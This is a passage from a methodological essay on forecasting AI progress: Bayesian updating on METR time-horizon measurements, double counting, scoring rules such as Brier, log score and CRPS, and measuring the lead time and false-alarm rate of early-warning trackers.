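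The 122-day doubling time needs to be checked for hindsight. The horizon doubled every 115 days from o3 to Opus 4.6, so anyone who chose the 122-day figure after seeing those readings would have fitted the hypothesis to the evidence that then confirmed it. A faster trend was certainly under discussion in spring 2025. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024, which fits Todd's account of having been unsure between the two trends.

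That justifies including a fast hypothesis, but not the exact rate. METR's January fits for models since 2024 gave doubling times of 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. At 89 days, the fast hypothesis would have predicted a horizon of over 11 hours for Opus 4.5, but METR measured five. The forecaster should therefore spread the fast hypothesis over a range of rates and record that range before the next model comes out. Without such a record from April 2025, the 85% only demonstrates the arithmetic and is not evidence that a tracker would have given early warning.

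### Counting evidence twice

Multiplying the table's three ratios treats them as independent, but all three compare a model with o3, so an error in o3's horizon affects every row. If that horizon was really 145 minutes, well inside METR's interval of 74 to 201, the ratios become 0.77, 0.40 and 4.7, and the fast hypothesis ends at 38%. This suggests that forecasters can find double counting by changing one input and checking how many ratios change.

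To account for the overlap properly, the forecaster has to calculate the probability of all three readings together. Suppose half of the variance in each comparison comes from o3's measurement and half from the later model's. The errors in any two comparisons then have a correlation of 0.5, and the combined ratio falls from 13.2 to 9.3, which gives the Fast hypothesis a final probability of 80%.

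That calculation treats departures from the trend as measurement error. If they are instead real bursts and lulls in progress, each one changes the level from which later growth starts, and she should compare each model with the previous one. Opus 4.6's horizon was 1.17 doublings longer than that of Opus 4.5, released only 73 days earlier. Slow predicts 0.35 doublings in that time and fast predicts 0.60. Both are far too low, so the likelihood ratio of fast to slow is only about 2. With the same error of 0.5 for each step, the probability of fast ends at 44%. There are too few readings to tell which treatment is right.

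Double counting is harder to find when the same evidence affects a forecast in more than one way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained why the AI Futures Project had brought forward its forecasts for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would give up all of its human software engineers to keep. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that he shortened his estimate of the doubling time because new models, including Opus 4.6, had kept to the faster trend. Another was that Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Making both changes is legitimate if the model was more useful in practice than its measured horizon implied, but if he was impressed by the same long tasks that raised the horizon, he counted them twice. Readers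 could tell which happened if they had a log of the observation behind each change.

When the overlap is too complicated to model, the forecaster can use a crude remedy called tempering, which raises each likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, the tracker's combined ratio of 13.2 becomes √13.2 ≈ 3.6, and the final probability of fast is 61%. For the five duplicated observations in the first section's example, a power of 0.2 restores the single ratio of 1.5.

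With normal errors, tempering by 0.25 is equivalent to making the assumed error twice as large, which is why an error of 1 doubling left the fast hypothesis at 45%. Forecasters should base the tempering factor on past performance on similar questions, as in an experiment described later, because a forecaster who picks it after seeing the evidence can use it to reduce the weight of results she dislikes. Tempering also weakens good evidence as well as duplicated evidence. It keeps the forecast closer to the prior, so if the prior underestimated the pace of progress, the warning will come later.

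### Bent likelihoods and selective reporting

Without inventing any evidence, a forecaster who wants a particular answer can get anything from 23% to 85% in the table by choosing among defensible values for Opus 4.6. She can guard against this by writing down, before a model's release, which published figure she will use and what each hypothesis predicts for it. Afterwards she can recompute the ratios from those predictions and compare them with the ones she recorded. If the differences usually favour the same hypothesis, she has been skewing her ratios towards it.

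Verbal descriptions of evidence make it easier to update too far, because they leave out the rival hypothesis. When METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a forum user, tdko, described one of the results as strong evidence against the "superexponential" model from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which progress keeps accelerating. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds four times in five) of 25 minutes, and that model's curve would put the figure at four hours by the end of the year. The result may well have been strong evidence against such a steep curve, but GPT-5's 50% horizon gave a ratio of only 0.76 between the 207-day and 122-day hypotheses on the figures then available. A tracker that recorded only "strong evidence against fast progress" would have shifted its probabilities for those two hypotheses much too far.

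Selective reporting also distorts the likelihoods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has ten similar tests, and its new model has a 60% chance of passing each one under fast and a 20% chance under slow. A pass on a test that the forecaster named in advance has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the company runs all ten and announces only that its model passed one, the relevant probability is that of at least one pass. If the tests are independent, this is almost 100% under fast and 89% under slow, so the ratio falls to 1.12.

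METR's policy is to publish any estimate it has confidence in once a model is public, so bad results should still appear. But it has limited capacity and warns readers not to treat its list as complete. A copy of its page with updates to May 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured. The worked example also leaves out GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although METR had added both by 4 February. A real tracker would need a rule for which models to include, such as every model that sets a new record on METR's chart.

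Companies have more direct reasons to choose what they release. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish justified the redactions in METR's November report by saying the data was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research. That explanation is plausible whether or not the hidden data supported METR's conclusion, so the redactions should barely change a tracker's probabilities. But they limit how far outsiders can check the published estimate, so she should widen its margin of error.

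METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the forecaster may learn only that a strong model's horizon exceeds 16 hours. She then has to compare how probable that result is under each hypothesis, instead of using a specific horizon. On 8 May 2026, it would have had a probability of 64% under the fast hypothesis and 1.3% under the slow one, a ratio of about 50. With an error of 1 doubling, the ratio would be only 4. The larger ratio depends on the far tail of a normal curve, for which she has no data.

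### When no hypothesis fits

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with one another, so it can produce near-certainty in one of them even when all of them fit the data poorly. If a reading falls two doublings above the fast line and three above the slow one, with an error of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is exp[(3² − 2²)/0.5], or about 22,000 to 1 in favour of fast. Yet the reading is four standard deviations from what fast predicted. The sensible conclusion is that the list lacks a good hypothesis or the measurement went wrong, so it would be a mistake to report more than 99.9% confidence in fast.

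She therefore needs a second check alongside the ratio. Before each release, she can calculate the range that should contain 95% of readings under each hypothesis. If the result falls outside all of these ranges, she should stop updating and look for an explanation. She should do the same if a run of results misses every hypothesis's prediction in the same direction, even by smaller amounts. If the result falls outside the range for only one hypothesis, as the Opus 4.6 result did for slow, she can update as usual. When she adds a hypothesis, its prior comes out of the "none of these" remainder, as before.

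Results from real work give a reason to add a hypothesis now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. For October, the tracker's slow hypothesis predicts a 50% horizon of about 13 hours and its fast hypothesis about 45 hours. Neither prediction fits these results, because the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks of two to eight hours.

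Both hypotheses are about METR's tests, and OpenAI measured something else, so this result refutes neither. Nor is it evidence for slow just because 13 is closer to 3 than 45 is. The forecaster needs to add a claim about how well test performance carries over to other work. She could split each hypothesis into a version in which the gap stays constant and one in which it widens.

METR's later work points to a similar division. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next capability update, was published in November and added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful.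 A tracker with one growth rate for all capabilities cannot represent that result. Because the tasks changed, the forecaster should also re-estimate the earlier models on the new suite, or start a new series, before she compares models.

### Predictable updating

A forecaster's expected future probability should equal her present one. The previous section applied this rule to a single yes-or-no indicator, but it holds for any amount of future evidence. If she expects next year's models to convince her that progress is fast, she already has reason to raise her probability. Joe Carlsmith made this argument in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, observing that people may accept in the abstract that powerful AI is coming and still feel much more worried when they see it up close. If they can foresee that reaction and think it will be justified, they should be more worried now.

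In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly asked people who shortened their forecasts after METR's November report what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say. Anyone who had expected roughly what METR found should have changed their forecast very little.

The rule also limits how often large revisions should happen. If a forecaster puts the fast hypothesis at 30%, she should give it at most a 35% chance (30/85) of ever reaching 85%. If it got there more often, its average future value would be above 30%. A single rise from 30% to 85% doesn't prove that she made an earlier mistake. But if she keeps twenty separate trackers, each with a hypothesis at 30%, and fifteen later reach 85%, her priors were too low or her updates are too large.

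A run of changes in one direction is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance this year should usually lower that figure a little after a month with no sign of one, and on rare occasions raise it a lot. On average, the small falls and rare jumps cancel out. So the forecaster has to check the size of the changes as well as their direction.

Published dates are harder to check, because the rule applies to probabilities, not medians. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier in April 2026 and again, slightly, in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved them much earlier still. Three moves in the same direction could mean the group kept underreacting, but there are only three, and the November headline was about automating all AI research, a later milestone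 than automating coding. A log of the probability of reaching the same milestone before a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, would allow a proper test.

With enough entries of that kind, a forecaster can test whether one change in her forecast predicts the next. If she is updating well, the correlation between successive changes should be close to zero. If rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls, she is reacting too slowly, as anchoring would cause. If rises and falls tend to alternate, she is overreacting, perhaps because she counts the same news more than once.

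Another test compares how much her probability moved with how much her uncertainty fell. She measures movement by squaring each change and adding the squares, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50% and zero when she is certain. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the total movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. In the worked example, the squared changes add up to 0.30, while p(1 − p) fell by 0.08, from 0.21 to 0.13. One surprising model can cause an excess that large in a single tracker, so she would have to pool the logs of many questions before drawing a conclusion. If the excess were that large over many trackers, it would be a clear sign of overreaction.

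## Scoring the forecasts

Once some of a tracker's questions have resolved, its keeper can compare her probabilities with the outcomes using a scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Some natural formulas are not proper. For example, if the penalty is the distance between forecast and outcome, someone who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

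### Three scoring rules

The Brier score is the average over questions of (p − o)², the squared distance between the forecast p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. With this score, the forecaster in the example expects 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so reporting the honest forecast gives the better expected score. Brier developed the idea for weather forecasts in 1950, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020).

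The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is again better. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes:

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |

The Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecaster who gave a breakthrough a 1% chance from one who gave it 0.1%, although the second would need evidence ten times as strong to reach the same probability. The logarithmic score separates them, but one very confident mistake can outweigh dozens of good forecasts, and a forecast of 0% for something that happens receives an infinite penalty.

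For a date or a benchmark result, the forecaster gives a whole probability distribution. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for a date is

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{s ≥ t})² ds

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date s, t is the date on which it happens, and 1{s ≥ t} is 1 from that date on and 0 before it. At each date, the integrand is the Brier score for the question "has it happened yet?", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all dates, so it is in units of time.

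Suppose one forecaster spreads her probability evenly over the next 24 months, another is certain of month 9, and the event happens in month 6. The CRPS penalises probability placed far from the actual date more than probability placed near it. It gives the first forecaster a penalty of 3.5 months and the second a penalty of 3 months, since the CRPS of a single-date forecast is the size of the miss. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability density at the actual date, so it gives no credit for a near miss. Its penalty is 3.2 for the first forecaster and infinite for the second.

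Many published AI forecasts give only a median date. Evaluators should score medians by absolute error and means by squared error. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, simulated 10,000 product failures to show the effect of using the wrong score. When they scored mean forecasts by absolute error, a forecaster who systematically predicted failures too early beat one who had the same information and the correct probabilities. When they scored median forecasts by absolute error, the forecaster with the correct probabilities did better.

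### Log scores and Bayes factors

The logarithmic score has a direct connection to Bayes' rule. Suppose A and B forecast a series of questions in turn, and both see each answer before forecasting the next question. Multiplying together the probabilities that A gave to the actual answers gives A's probability for the whole record D, or P_A(D). The sum of A's log scores is therefore S_A = −ln P_A(D), and the same holds for B. Subtracting one from the other gives

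S_B − S_A = ln [P_A(D) / P_B(D)]

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor, the likelihood ratio for the whole record. If B's total is 2.3 higher than A's, the record was ten times as probable under A's forecasts as under B's. The tracker in the previous section compared its two hypotheses in the same way. Its combined ratio of 13.2 in favour of fast progress corresponds to a difference of 2.58 in their summed log scores. Updating by Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by its prior and its past log score.

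The identity holds only with one forecast per question. Adding twelve monthly scores for a single question would count its answer twelve times. If A and B made all their forecasts before seeing any answers, multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the questions are independent.

Some evaluators divide a forecast's score by that of a reference forecast to get a "skill score". *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) argues that this introduces bias and that the result can no longer be interpreted as the two forecasters' relative skill. An evaluator who wants the Bayes factor needs the plain difference between the two scores.

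### The Brier Index

Brier scores are hard to read because they are in squared units. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

On the new scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always saying 50% scores 50. In early 2026, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting ability, and the best AI systems had 0.103. These scores convert to 70.6 and 67.9 on the new scale.

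Someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't scores only 51 on the index despite being on the right side every time, so the index is not a percentage of correct answers. It is also not strictly proper, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction. For a single question it reduces to the absolute error, which rewards forecasters for reporting more extreme probabilities than they believe. With ten independent questions, the report with the best expected score is already very close to the honest one, provided that the evaluator averages the Brier scores before taking the square root.

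### Why a good score is not an early signal

Evaluators usually score a forecast that changes over time by averaging its Brier score over the days the question was open. In this invented example, two questions each stay open for twelve months, and one resolves yes and the other no.

| Forecaster | Forecasts on the "yes" question | Brier | Forecasts on the "no" question | Brier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
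| A | 30% for six months, then 90% | 0.25 | 30% throughout | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| B | 30% for nine months, then 95% | 0.37 | 30% throughout | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| C | 60% throughout | 0.16 | 60% throughout | 0.36 | 0.26 |

On the "yes" question alone, C has the best score despite never noticing the change or updating. A detected the change three months before B but still scores worse than C. Including the "no" question shows that C's 60% carried no information, and C falls to last place.

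How well this correction works depends on the mix of questions. With these forecasts, C beats A whenever more than three-quarters of the questions resolve yes. That could easily happen when AI advances faster than most people expect, so a forecaster who is always optimistic could rank first in the very period that early warning is meant to detect.

The average also does not reflect the order of the forecasts. A scored 0.25 on the "yes" question, as would someone who said 50% all year or someone who started at 90% and dropped to 30% halfway through. To find out who was early, an evaluator has to record when each forecast rose and also count false alarms.

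Changing the weights doesn't solve this. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that ordinary averaging covers only the days when a person had a forecast, so it rewards waiting. Someone who first answers the "yes" question in the twelfth month, with 95%, scores 0.0025. Filling in the missing months at 50% raises that score to 0.23, which is still better than A's.

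Schuler and colleagues prefer to give errors more weight as the question nears its end. With weights rising steadily from 1 in the first month to 12 in the last, A scores 0.14, C 0.16 and B 0.28. A now has the best score, but the first three months carry only 8% of the total weight, compared with 25% in a plain average. Schuler and colleagues argue that forecasting gets easier as information accumulates, so someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky. This is a reasonable way to identify skilled forecasters, but a government that needs nine months to respond gains nothing from accuracy in the last three. Reversing the weights to favour the early months gives A 0.36 and leaves C on 0.16, which rewards the optimist even more.

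### Questions that can resolve early

A question about a milestone usually closes when the milestone arrives, which can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Suppose an evaluator averages each question's daily scores over the days it was open. A day in a question that closed after six months then counts twice as much as a day in one that ran for twelve. If a forecaster believes a twelve-month question has a 30% chance of a yes, and that the yes would come at six months, she gets the best expected score by reporting 46% until then. The evaluator can remove this incentive by scoring the days after the milestone as zero and always dividing the sum of the daily scores by the full twelve months.

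Impatience can have the same effect. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, considered people who value a reward more if it comes sooner. A prediction that something will happen can prove right at any time, whereas a prediction that it won't has to wait for the deadline. If a person discounts the later reward, early success gets extra weight in her calculation. Let p be her true probability of the event, e the part of p that falls in the earlier of two periods, and r the extra value, as a proportion, that she places on a reward in that period. Under the Brier score, her best report is

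(p + er) / (1 + er)

With p at 50%, e at 20% and r at 0.5, she reports about 55%.

They looked for this pattern on Metaculus, which awards reputation points once a question resolves. For 202 active forecasters, they compared questions with a fixed resolution date, such as elections, with questions that could resolve yes at any time before a deadline. When events happened 70% of the time, the average forecast was about 70% on the fixed-date questions and 79% on the others. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's own forecasts on the two types of question and balanced the topics. They couldn't completely rule out a cognitive bias, but on a few questions that asked whether something would *not* happen, forecasts were too low, as expected if forecasters were impatient.

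Only about 3% of the predictions on the open-date questions concerned AI, and most forecasts were for less than a year ahead. If the effect also applies to AI milestones, published forecasts give earlier dates than people actually expect. In that case, the effect can't explain why most groups expected slower progress than occurred, and it may have made their error look smaller.

Hoga and Lehmann discuss three ways to deal with forecasters' impatience. Raising later rewards to offset it requires knowing how impatient forecasters are, correcting the forecasts afterwards requires knowing how much they exaggerate, and abolishing rewards removes a reason to be careful. Hoga and Lehmann favour asking whether the event will have happened by a fixed date and paying only on that date, even if the answer is known months before. Asking about several dates approximates a full distribution over when the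 event will happen. This doesn't remove informal rewards, since a public figure who correctly predicts a breakthrough gets the credit at once.

### Comparing forecasters on the same questions

When forecasters answer different sets of questions, their average scores mostly reflect how hard the questions were. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) analysed 12 configurations of AI forecasting systems on 400 ForecastBench questions, with five runs of each. Differences between questions accounted for 62% of the variance in performance, and differences between methods for under 3%. The rest came from variation between runs and from different methods doing better on different questions. The questions were not about AI progress, and differences between forecasters might account for a larger share if the forecasters were less alike than these 12 related configurations.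 Even so, comparing a tracker with an expert without accounting for question difficulty could easily hide a real difference between them or show a false one.

When forecasters have answered different questions, an evaluator can compare them by averaging the differences between their scores on the questions they share. This is called paired comparison. Murphy's own system had an overall Brier Index of 73.3 on two sets of questions. Grok 4.20 answered only the first set and scored 70.5, and Foresight-32B answered only the second and scored 69.3. On the questions each shared with Murphy's system, Grok trailed by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points instead of 2.8, and Foresight trailed by a statistically significant 5.6 points instead of 4.0.

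When forecasts change over time, the evaluator should also compare forecasts made on the same date, because someone who answers in November has more information than someone who answered in March. If the two forecasters didn't answer the same questions, the evaluator can use ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment instead. For questions from prediction markets, the adjustment subtracts the squared error of the market price from each forecaster's score, then adds back the average difficulty. Many AI milestones have no prediction market, and the price in a thinly traded one would be a poor measure of difficulty.

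Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, it takes many questions to show which one is better. Suppose the true probability is always 40%, and one forecaster says 40% while the other says 30%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 Brier points per question, but the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.1 across questions. The expected advantage would reach twice its standard error only after about 380 independent questions. Questions that all depend on the same model release are not independent, so in practice the number would be higher.

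Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. This lack makes it hard to measure calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Evaluators often measure calibration by splitting the Brier score into components, but Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, note that the standard methods assume repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. These methods don't carry over easily to mixed topics, different time spans and forecasts that change.

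### Choosing the scale

A rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Both are doublings, and the increases in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) are similar, at 0.71 and 0.81. But the second rise is five times as large in percentage points. A CRPS computed in percentage points therefore gives little weight to changes near the bottom of the scale, where the earliest signs of a new capability are likely to appear.

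The choice of scale can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Suppose results on two benchmarks are 4% and 20%. A predicted 4% and 16%, while B predicted 2% and 20%. In percentage points, A's total error is 4 and B's is 2. In doublings, A's is 0.32 and B's is 1. Both scales can give proper scores, so propriety is no reason to prefer either, and the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results. The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores avoids the problem, because rescaling the benchmark changes both scores by the same amount.

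A logarithmic scale can exaggerate small differences between low scores. On a test with 50 problems, going from 2% to 4% means solving two problems instead of one, which could be luck. The evaluator can allow for this by scoring forecasts of the number of problems solved, with sampling error included in each forecast.

The scale also affects extrapolation. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted straight lines to the forecasting performance of AI systems to estimate when they would match superforecasters. The same results gave March 2027 with Brier scores and May 2027 with the Brier Index.

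### Ambiguous and withdrawn benchmarks

Even a precise benchmark question can become ambiguous. For example, a question about whether METR would report a time horizon of at least 12 hours by the end of February 2026 might have resolved yes at the time and no after METR's correction in March. Specifying which version of the data to use and what day to check it could have prevented this ambiguity.

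Other benchmarks stop being informative. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning AI systems score so close to the maximum that the scores no longer reflect further progress. Test material has also leaked into their training data, so a forecasting question can resolve yes without the advance in capability it was meant to detect.

When a question can no longer be resolved as written, the simplest response is to cancel it, but this can bias the comparison. If an organisation retires a benchmark because AI systems have mastered it, cancellation removes the questions on which forecasters who expected fast progress would have scored best. It is fairer to name a replacement test or a panel of judges when the question opens. If neither is possible, the evaluator can report the comparison both without the cancelled questions and with them scored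 on the last valid result.

A panel adds uncertainty because the forecaster must also predict its verdict. If she thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of reaching a milestone, and that the judges would have an 80% chance of accepting it if it did, her forecast is 48%, assuming they would never accept a failure. Her score then depends partly on how well she understands the judges. She can log the two probabilities separately so that a surprising verdict doesn't change her view of AI.

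### Forecasts that will not resolve for decades

Some forecasts concern dates too distant to wait for, but scoring only the events that have already happened favours people who predict too early. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, 21% of the products had failed after four months. On those products alone, the forecaster who always predicted failure too early had an average CRPS of 0.24 months, better than the 0.32 months of the forecaster with the correct probabilities.

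They recommend a threshold-weighted CRPS, which includes every question but stops the integral at a fixed date τ. If the event hasn't happened by then, the score is

∫₀^τ F(s)² ds

This penalises the forecaster for the probability she gave to earlier dates. With the cut-off at six months, the correct forecaster scored 0.23 and the early one 0.28, so the scores rank them correctly. The method works for full distributions, medians and other percentiles, but Taggart and colleagues prove that no equivalent exists for a mean date. People who publish long-range AI forecasts should therefore give percentiles.

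The method can't score the part of a forecast that lies beyond the cut-off. Suppose one person spreads the arrival of advanced AI evenly over the next 20 years and another spreads it over the next 40. If it hasn't arrived after five years, their scores are 0.10 and 0.03 years. Two people who rule out the next ten years would both score zero, even if one expects advanced AI in 2040 and the other in 2070.

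Another substitute is to score forecasts on short-term questions for which the long-term hypotheses imply different answers, such as a tracker's indicators. This produces results within months, but a good record on next year's benchmarks is evidence of accuracy about 2045 only if the trends that determine benchmark results also determine the long-term outcome.

Organisers can also reward people for predicting other people's opinions, such as the median forecast of a separate expert group or the verdict of a future panel. These predictions can be scored on schedule, and the method works well if the group is well informed and its members reason independently. But it penalises people who correctly see that the whole group is wrong, and those are the people an early-warning system needs most. Readers can also mistake a forecast that 25% of a panel will describe progress as "rapid" for a 25% probability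 of rapid progress.

Scoring a forecaster's current forecast against her later one has a similar defect, because she can score well by never changing her mind. The tests for predictable updating in the previous section avoid this and can be used even if the question hasn't resolved. However, they only measure whether successive forecasts are consistent with each other, and forecasts can stay consistent for decades and still be wrong.

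## Measuring lead time and designing a fair test

A test of early warning has to record when each forecast rose. Suppose the keeper of a tracker and a group of experts each publish a monthly probability that AI systems will reach a certain milestone before a deadline. A forecaster raises an alarm in the first month that their probability crosses a threshold fixed in advance, and the lead time is the time from the alarm to the milestone. A forecaster who raises no alarm before the milestone has missed it. An alarm is false if the deadline passes without the milestone being reached, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unreached milestones for which the forecaster raised an alarm.

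A forecaster who gives every milestone a 99% chance on the day its question opens catches every milestone that happens, with the longest possible lead time, but her false-alarm rate is 100%. A lead time is therefore uninformative without a false-alarm rate, and comparing two lead times is fair only if their false-alarm rates are about the same.

### Twelve invented milestones

In this illustration, AI systems reach eight of twelve milestones before their deadlines. The table lists the lead times in months, with zero for a miss.

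| Milestone | Tracker, 60% threshold | Experts, 60% threshold | Tracker, 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 8 |
| C | 11 | 8 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| F | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| G | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| H | 2 | 0 (miss) | 0 (miss) |
| Median lead | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms among the four unreached milestones | 2 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 60%, the tracker had a median lead of nine months and the experts had five. But the tracker raised alarms for two of the four milestones that never arrived, while the experts raised none. Raising the tracker's threshold to 80% removed both false alarms and cut its median lead to five months, the same as the experts'. The tracker's apparent advantage therefore came entirely from a threshold that allowed more false alarms. The experts might also have had a lead of nine months if the evaluator had lowered their threshold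 until they raised two false alarms.

The evaluator has to include misses in the calculation. If milestone H, which the tracker missed, were left out, the tracker's median lead at 80% would rise to six months, so the miss would improve its result.

Four unreached milestones are too few to measure a false-alarm rate. If both methods were equally prone to false alarms and gave two in total, the two alarms would come from the same method about 43% of the time. A method with no false alarms on four milestones could still have a true rate as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. The measured rate also depends on which milestones are included. Adding eight that nobody considers plausible would cut the tracker's rate at the 60% threshold from two in four to two in twelve.

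A sound forecast can still produce a false alarm. If a well-calibrated forecaster raises each alarm just as her probability reaches 60%, about 40% of her alarms should be false. The tracker raised ten alarms at that threshold and two were false, slightly better than the four or so that its probabilities implied.

### Choosing the thresholds

Using the same threshold for both methods can be unfair, because averaging experts' forecasts can make the group's probability too cautious. The Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a series of forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community from 2011 to 2015, found that this often happened. Each person holds only part of the evidence, and an average does not add the parts together. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) explains that the team corrected for this by averaging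 the forecasts as odds and then raising the result to a power estimated from past questions. With a power of 2, for illustration, a group average of 55% becomes 60%. If the threshold for an alarm lies between those two figures, the same experts with the same information would raise an alarm only after the correction.

The evaluator can avoid this problem by giving each method its own threshold, chosen to produce the same false-alarm rate. Correcting a method's forecasts without changing their order then has no effect on its alarms. To set the threshold, the evaluator can take the method's highest forecast for each unreached milestone in an earlier set. If there were ten such milestones and the top three of these forecasts were 82%, 71% and 64%, a threshold of 75% would have allowed one false alarm in ten. The evaluator should then measure lead times on new milestones, since a threshold fitted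 to one set will look better on that set than on the next.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what people will do in response to an alarm. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if the milestone arrives. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the milestone is above C/L. If preparing costs a government a tenth of the loss it would avoid, it should act once the probability passes 10%, and it can tolerate many false alarms. If preparing costs 80% of the loss, it should wait until the probability passes 80%. An evaluator who doesn't know who will use the forecasts can report the lead time at several false-alarm rates.

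Longer leads are also not always more useful. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose measuring a forecast's usefulness by multiplying its accuracy by how promptly it arrives, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives a score of zero to both an instant forecast with no accuracy and a perfect one that comes too late to act on. They present the formula as a hypothesis, but it explains why an extra four months could be very useful to an organisation that needs eight months to respond and useless to one that needs two years.

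The date a question opens can also distort the results. If the tracker already gives a milestone a 70% chance when the question opens, the tracker's recorded lead depends only on how early the organisers opened the question. They should therefore open questions well before they expect any forecast to cross the alarm threshold. If a forecast still starts above the threshold, they can record its lead as "at least" the time from opening to the milestone.

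### Superforecasters' accuracy at a distance

Forecasting tournaments provide a partial precedent. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead, across all four years of the tournament. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters A Decade of Stochastic Dominance* (2021), a white paper from the company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports an even larger gap. Users of the company's public forecasting site had a larger average error 30 days before a question resolved than superforecasters had on any day up to 300 days before.

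These figures measure average error over all questions, including those on which nothing happened, so they can't be read as lead times of 200 or 270 days. Suppose only one of ten possible events occurs, and a forecaster gives all ten a 5% chance throughout. Her average Brier score is about 0.09 at every distance from the outcome, which is very good, yet she never raises an alarm. The superforecasters may well have seen events coming earlier, but to find out, someone would have to check when the daily forecasts on each question crossed a threshold and count the false alarms.

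The figures also do not isolate the effect of any one method. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, found that superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions two years in a row. If they had only been lucky, their accuracy would have slipped back towards the average. The researchers attribute the result to a mixture of ability, task-specific skills, motivation and a better working environment. Anyone who compares people using a tracker with a panel of experts could mistake the effects of these factors for the effect of the tracker.

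Diligence could explain some of the gap. In a forum discussion titled *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, a participant in the tournament recalled that the best performers followed the news closely and kept updating. The participant said that they sometimes changed a forecast a couple of days before the question closed, when the event had already happened or failed to happen, and that this noticeably improved their scores. In the Good Judgment Project's data, how often forecasters updated was also the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. A tracker updated every month could easily be earlier than experts surveyed once a year, even if Bayes' rule contributed nothing.

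Kokotajlo also warns against applying the 300-day result to other kinds of question. Information stays useful for only days when forecasting next week's weather, but for decades when forecasting the climate. The tournament's questions were mostly about geopolitical events less than a year away, so we can infer little about AI milestones from the size of the gap.

### Alarms within training runs

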